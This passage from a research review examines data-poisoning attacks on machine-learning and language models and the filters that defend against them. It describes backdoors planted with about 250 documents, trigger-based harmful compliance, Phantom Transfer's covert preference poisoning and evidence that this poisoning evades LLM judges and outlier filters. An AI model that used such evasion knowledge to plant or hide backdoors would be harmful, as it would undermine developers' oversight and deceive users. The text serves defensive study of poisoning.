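after scaling the two terms to be comparable. An attacker with α at 1 cares only about damage, and one with α at 0.1 cares mostly about staying hidden.

Stealthier poison did less damage to an undefended model, as Frederickson and colleagues would predict. But with α at 0.1, most defences left the model less accurate than it would have been undefended. The results for neural networks were similar, and on the loan data the defences did worse with neural networks than with linear models.

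A defence can make things worse because it scores examples with a model that the poison has already shifted. If enough poisoned points lie close to the clean ones, the shifted model fits the poison better than it fits some of the clean data. TRIM then removes clean examples and keeps the poison. In one artificial example this began at about 24 percent poison, even though TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points. Amounts this large would be unusual in email. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider networks of sensors, where one flaw in a common device might let an attacker control many of them with little extra effort. The attacker could then make each poisoned reading weaker and send more of them.

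Their own defence, BayesClean, fits a model that estimates its own uncertainty, then removes examples too far from the model's prediction relative to that uncertainty. Poison that conflicts with the clean data increases the uncertainty and widens the accepted range, so BayesClean removes fewer clean examples by mistake. It does not need an estimate of how much poison there is. It did better than most of the other defences once poison made up more than 20 to 30 percent of the data, but none of the tests used poison designed specifically to pass it.

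## Filtering training data for language models

A large language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from billions of tokens of text. Strangers write much of this text on the public web, just as they wrote training data for spam filters and intrusion detectors. Developers filter the text before training. The term "data filtering" now covers both removing content that a reader could recognise as unwanted, such as pornography or private phone numbers, and removing poison that an attacker has disguised as ordinary text. A filter that is very good at removing pornography can still miss all of the poison.

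### Removing content that nobody is hiding

Most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicate passages, personal data and "not safe for work" material before training. Developers seldom publish how much they removed or how well the filtering worked.

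O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran an open test. They wanted to keep a model ignorant of biology that could help somebody build a weapon. Their filter has three steps:

1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics, which gives a blocklist.
2. A program searches every training document for those terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared about 92 percent of the main training documents.
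3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest and rejects those that look too close to the unwanted topics.

The classifier took less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist had flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the main training documents and 9.36 percent of a smaller, higher-quality set that they used at the end of training. When they used the classifier on the smaller set, they removed only 4.96 percent, because the classifier labeled nearly half of the flagged documents harmless.

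O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They tested the models' knowledge with a public quiz about biology that is related to weapons work but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25 percent, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

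Anyone who downloads a filtered model can try to restore the missing knowledge by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, while defences added after training usually fail within a few hundred. The attack took only 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the computing power needed would not be much of an obstacle. Collecting the text might be, since the quiz and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce.

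The filtered models still answered questions about dangerous information well when given a passage containing the answer. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts, which a model can learn from only a few documents, but not on general tendencies such as rudeness.

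Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a harmless document may contain a few unwanted sentences. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, replaced medical tokens with a neutral marker and did not train on them. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

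In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used the removed documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. With a model of about 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make it predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. With filtering alone, the attacker needed only 0.10 million. Both amounts are far smaller than the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted, but the tests measured different things. Predicting medical prose somewhat better is probably much easier than learning the facts needed for a quiz.

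All this filtering is easier because the people who write the unwanted text are not trying to get past it. A virology paper contains virology terms because it could not convey its content without them. The developer also has examples of what to look for and can accept removing more text than necessary. Rathi and Radford found that even poor classifiers worked well with a lower cut-off and a long enough training run for the language model.

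### Outliers inside a neural network

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) cites the Berkeley work on RONI and explains why RONI cannot find the poisoned training examples that create a backdoor. Only the attacker knows the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor, so the defender has no held-out examples that contain it.

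Two defences from 2018 instead look for outliers inside the network. As a neural network processes an image, each layer turns it into a list of numbers called a representation. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges, while later layers respond to whatever helps the network choose an answer, which in a poisoned network includes the trigger.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this as follows:

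1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each class, such as "cat", collect the representations R(x) of all the training images with that label and subtract their average, R̄.
3. Find the direction v in which these representations vary most.
4. Give each image the score [(R(x) − R̄) · v]², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images from every class, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected in a class.
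6. Train a new network on the rest.

A group of poisoned examples can evade Koh and colleagues' SVD filter by becoming one of the main directions of the data, but doing so exposes them to this filter. Suppose 1,000 clean examples lie on a line, half at +1 and half at −1, and the poisoned examples lie 5 units from 0, at right angles to the line. Fifty poisoned examples account for more of the variation than the clean ones do, so they receive the highest scores. With only 40, the line is still the main direction, so the poisoned examples score 0 and the filter removes only clean examples.

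Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark, sometimes a single pixel. Before cleaning, the networks misclassified between 74 and 99.9 percent of marked test images. Cleaning removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images in most cases. In the worst case that they highlight, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the network trained on the cleaned data misclassified only 2.0 percent of marked images, against 1.2 percent for a network trained without any poisoned images.

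The procedure discards 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, to remove 250 poisoned images from one class. This did not reduce the networks' accuracy on ordinary images. When Tran and colleagues ran the same calculation on the raw images, the poisoned images did not stand out.

Chen and colleagues' activation clustering method also treats each class separately. It reduces the representations from the last hidden layer to ten numbers per example, then divides the examples into two groups. It always produces two groups, so the defender still has to find out whether one of them is poison. The most reliable test was to train another network without the suspect group and have it classify that group. If it mostly assigns the examples to another class, they are probably poisoned. Comparing the sizes of the groups takes less computation. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly,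 though sometimes 70 to 30, and the poison should form a much smaller group.

On handwritten digits with 10 percent poison, this method separated poison from clean data almost perfectly, while grouping the raw images was 59 percent accurate. Chen and colleagues also poisoned a collection of film reviews by adding a made-up word to positive reviews and labelling them negative. The method split the negative class into groups of 4,798 and 479 reviews, and the made-up word was prominent in the smaller group.

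Both defences work only if the network represents poisoned and clean examples differently, and attackers soon learned to avoid that difference. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images with no visible trigger and correct labels. The researchers specified which class they had poisoned and used the spectral method to select 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. In most tests it selected no poisoned images, whereas a random selection would have included about 17. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that some subtle triggers, including a single pixel, also leave poisoned and clean representations poorly separated.

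Researchers have since applied spectral signatures to models of program code, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). The method is harder to use on the text that trains a language model from scratch, because that text has no class labels to divide it by. The developer would also have to train the model once to find the poison and again after removing it.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

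Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that planting a simple backdoor takes a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, rather than a fixed percentage of the training data. Earlier studies usually measured poison as a percentage, which made large models look safe, since 0.1 percent of a huge collection is more text than most attackers could plant. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more text, as developers do. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

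The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

The same pattern held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an existing model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

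The result covers simple behaviours in models much smaller than today's largest. A similar backdoor slowly weakened when the researchers continued training on clean text. They did not test whether backdoors survive the full safety training that a developer would normally add.

An attack that needs the same number of poisoned documents however large the training set is poses a serious problem for filters that remove a fixed percentage of the data. Suppose that clean documents are about as long as poisoned ones, and that a filter removes the most unusual 5 percent, as in the experiments by Koh and colleagues. The last column assumes that the filter finds all the poison.

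| Parameters | Training documents | Share poisoned | Documents removed | Removed per poisoned document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 7.1 million | 0.0035% | 360,000 | 1,400 |
| 2 billion | 24 million | 0.001% | 1.2 million | 4,800 |
| 7 billion | 83 million | 0.0003% | 4.2 million | 17,000 |
| 13 billion | 155 million | 0.00016% | 7.7 million | 31,000 |

As the collection grows, a filter that discards 5 percent of it throws away more clean text to remove the same 250 poisoned documents, and it may well miss them. If the poison looks like ordinary text, the filter removes about 13 of the 250, and an attacker can make up for the loss by sending 264. Even a filter that removes 98.4 percent of the poison leaves about 250 documents if the attacker sends 15,600, which is 0.01 percent of the largest collection.

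The developer could instead set the cut-off to match the expected share of poison. For the largest model, that means removing the 250 strangest documents out of 155 million. This would remove all the poison only if every poisoned document looked stranger than all the clean ones, including garbled pages and broken tables.

Tran and colleagues' own guarantee shows the same difficulty. Their method is certain to find nearly all the poison if

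(distance between the clean and poisoned averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where ε is the poisoned share and σ limits the spread of each group in any direction. At 5 percent poison, the averages must be 11σ apart. At 0.00016 percent, they must be about 1,900σ apart. The method may work at shorter distances, but nothing guarantees it.

Levine and Feizi's method of voting on predictions guarantees protection against a fixed number of added documents, but a developer would need at least 500 separate language models to cover 250 of them.

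### Filters that read the text

Filters for fine-tuning data often examine the text directly. A word-frequency filter removes examples containing words that are suspiciously more common in the suspect data than in a trusted collection. Another kind of filter uses a language model to check whether each example looks harmful or manipulated.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a judge and three text anomaly detectors on poisoned contributions that resembled ordinary questions and answers. Most versions found no poison. The best one scored 0.378 on F1, which combines the share of poison found with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and equals 1 for a perfect filter.

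In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave the filters much more information. Their attack makes a model favour a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, after fine-tuning on innocent-looking questions and short answers. They tested basic filters, which assume only that the data might be poisoned, and informed ones. The informed judge received a description of the attack and its target, along with examples of what to look for. The informed word-frequency filter compared the data with a clean version of the same data set.

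On a standard backdoor set with an odd trigger word, the basic versions of both filters found every poisoned example. The informed judge also found all the poisoned examples in four other covert sets, including one where the word-frequency filter found none. These filters are therefore useful against many attacks.

The judge found at most 5.8 percent of the new poison, and the word-frequency filter found at most 5.4 percent. The basic filters removed 7.8 and 3.6 percent of a clean data set, so these detection rates are about the same as the filters' false positive rates.

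Draganov and colleagues tested whether the preference survived by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the filtered data and asking it 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, country or leader. The table shows how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Target | 10% removed at random | Informed word-frequency filter | Informed judge | Every answer reworded |
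|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 80% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 88% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 20% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 52% | 56% | 44% |

With only 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little. Rewording every answer with another model helped most, but the preference was still strong for every target except Stalin. Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier for the same four targets, using labelled examples of the actual poison that no real defender would have. On a smaller version of GPT-4.1, the classifier stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

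Spectral signatures and activation clustering also failed, but the test was not fair to either method. Draganov and colleagues used representations from a separate, general-purpose model, whereas both methods were designed to use representations from the network trained on the poisoned data. Every example in these data sets was also poisoned, so there was no clean majority from which the poisoned examples could differ.

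The study's main limit is how much of the data it lets the attacker control. A developer who takes a whole data set from one hostile supplier might face such an attacker, but someone who can only add pages to the web would not control that much. The attack was also tailored to settings where a developer wants short answers. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human readers would notice a pattern, and they lacked the resources for enough repetitions to test each result for statistical significance.

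Checking the trained model sometimes worked better than checking the data. When the researchers questioned the models directly about their preferences, a judge found something odd in every test of the simple attack, compared with 30 percent of tests on a clean model. Direct questioning worked much less well when the attacker tied the preference to a trigger.

### When the percentage matters

Draganov and colleagues found that the success of their attack depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which had the same percentage of poison but twice as many poisoned examples.

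The two attacks teach the model different things, which explains the apparent conflict with Souly and colleagues. A reader made this point in a comment on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), a blog post by the Phantom Transfer team. A backdoor with a rare trigger changes the model's response to a phrase that clean text never contains, so no amount of clean text corrects that response. A general preference changes many ordinary answers, and every clean example pulls those answers back towards normal.

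The explanation is plausible, although neither team tested it directly. If it is right, adding clean data is a reasonable defence against a broad change in behaviour but a poor one against a backdoor. A developer who does not know which attack to expect cannot rely on a low count or a low percentage of poisoned examples for protection.

### A filter that chooses its own cut-off

TraceGuard, the filter for captioned images by Li and colleagues, avoids a fixed percentage. It produces five rankings of the examples from its six measures of suspicion, and counts how many rankings place each example in the top tenth. It then looks for the share p of the data that gives the highest value of

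p × (c − 2)

where c is the average count among the top-ranked examples minus the average count among the rest. Suppose the top 5 percent of examples have an average count of 4.5 and the rest 0.29. The value is 0.05 × 2.21, or 0.11. If the top 10 percent average 4.0 and the rest 0.11, the value rises to 0.19. At 20 percent, with averages of 2.3 and 0.05, it falls to 0.05. TraceGuard would therefore start with the top 10 percent, then adjust the selection by looking for shared phrases or sudden gaps in the measures.

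When Li and colleagues used TraceGuard's rankings with a fixed 5 percent cut against five attacks, between 59 and 100 percent of attempts still succeeded. With the adjustable cut, at most 3.2 percent did. Across all 19 attacks, the best competing filter found 47 percent of the poison and threw away 23 percent of the clean data, far worse than TraceGuard on both counts.

TraceGuard was tested against adaptive attackers, unlike most filters of the 2000s in their first tests, and some got past it, as described earlier. But for two attacks, it still found all the poison when the attacker changed only the wording of the target phrase, in up to eight ways.

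These results do not apply to the 250 documents. TraceGuard missed one attack's poison when it made up less than 5 percent of the data, and 5 percent of the largest collection in the table above would be 7.7 million documents. TraceGuard also compares images with their captions, so most of its measures have no equivalent for plain text. And it relies on coordinated poison leaving traces that a program can measure. Phantom Transfer's poison changes the model, but Draganov and colleagues, who made it, write that they do not know what it consists of.

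### Old assumptions in new filters

Several filters still assume that poison is rare. Activation clustering looks for the smaller of two groups, and spectral signatures need an upper limit on the amount of poison. Both methods also need enough poison to form a group or a direction. The data sets in Phantom Transfer contain too much poison for these filters, and those used by Souly and colleagues contain too little.

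Word-frequency filters and language-model judges rely on each poisoned example containing something suspicious. In 2018, Koh and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail for linear models, using poison that passed five outlier filters. Their attack used the filters' formulas. A language-model judge has no formula that an attacker can solve in the same way, but Phantom Transfer still passed the judges.

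Many filters also rely on trusted data. The word-frequency filter uses a reference collection and O'Brien and colleagues' classifier uses labelled documents, just as RONI used held-out mail. Trusted data clearly helps with recognisable content, but it may not be enough for hidden poison, since the informed word-frequency filter had a clean copy of the data set under attack.

Published papers document some of the descent from work in the 2000s. Chen and colleagues cite RONI, the Berkeley taxonomy and Kloft and Laskov's analysis of drifting detectors. Tran and colleagues cite the 2017 work on certified defences by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, and took their method from the same branch of statistics as SEVER. They also tried other researchers' techniques from that branch, which were built to counter attacks on overall accuracy, but these did not reliably find backdoors. Draganov and colleagues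 cite Koh and colleagues' attacks on outlier filters and reran both 2018 backdoor defences.

Other parallels are only resemblances. O'Brien and colleagues combine a blocklist and a classifier in much the same way that an intrusion detector passes its few alerts to a slower, more careful shadow server, but they present their filter as part of research on toxic and dangerous text. TraceGuard's count of agreeing rankings looks like the vote of micro-models, but Li and colleagues connect their choice of cut-off to statistical methods for finding sudden changes in a series.

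The two findings about quantity also have counterparts in the old detectors. A single packet could make Anagram miss an attack, however small its share of the traffic. In the detectors that Kloft and Laskov studied, the attacker's share of the traffic limited how much the attack could achieve. A language model learns in a far more complicated way than these detectors, and nobody has shown that the causes are the same.
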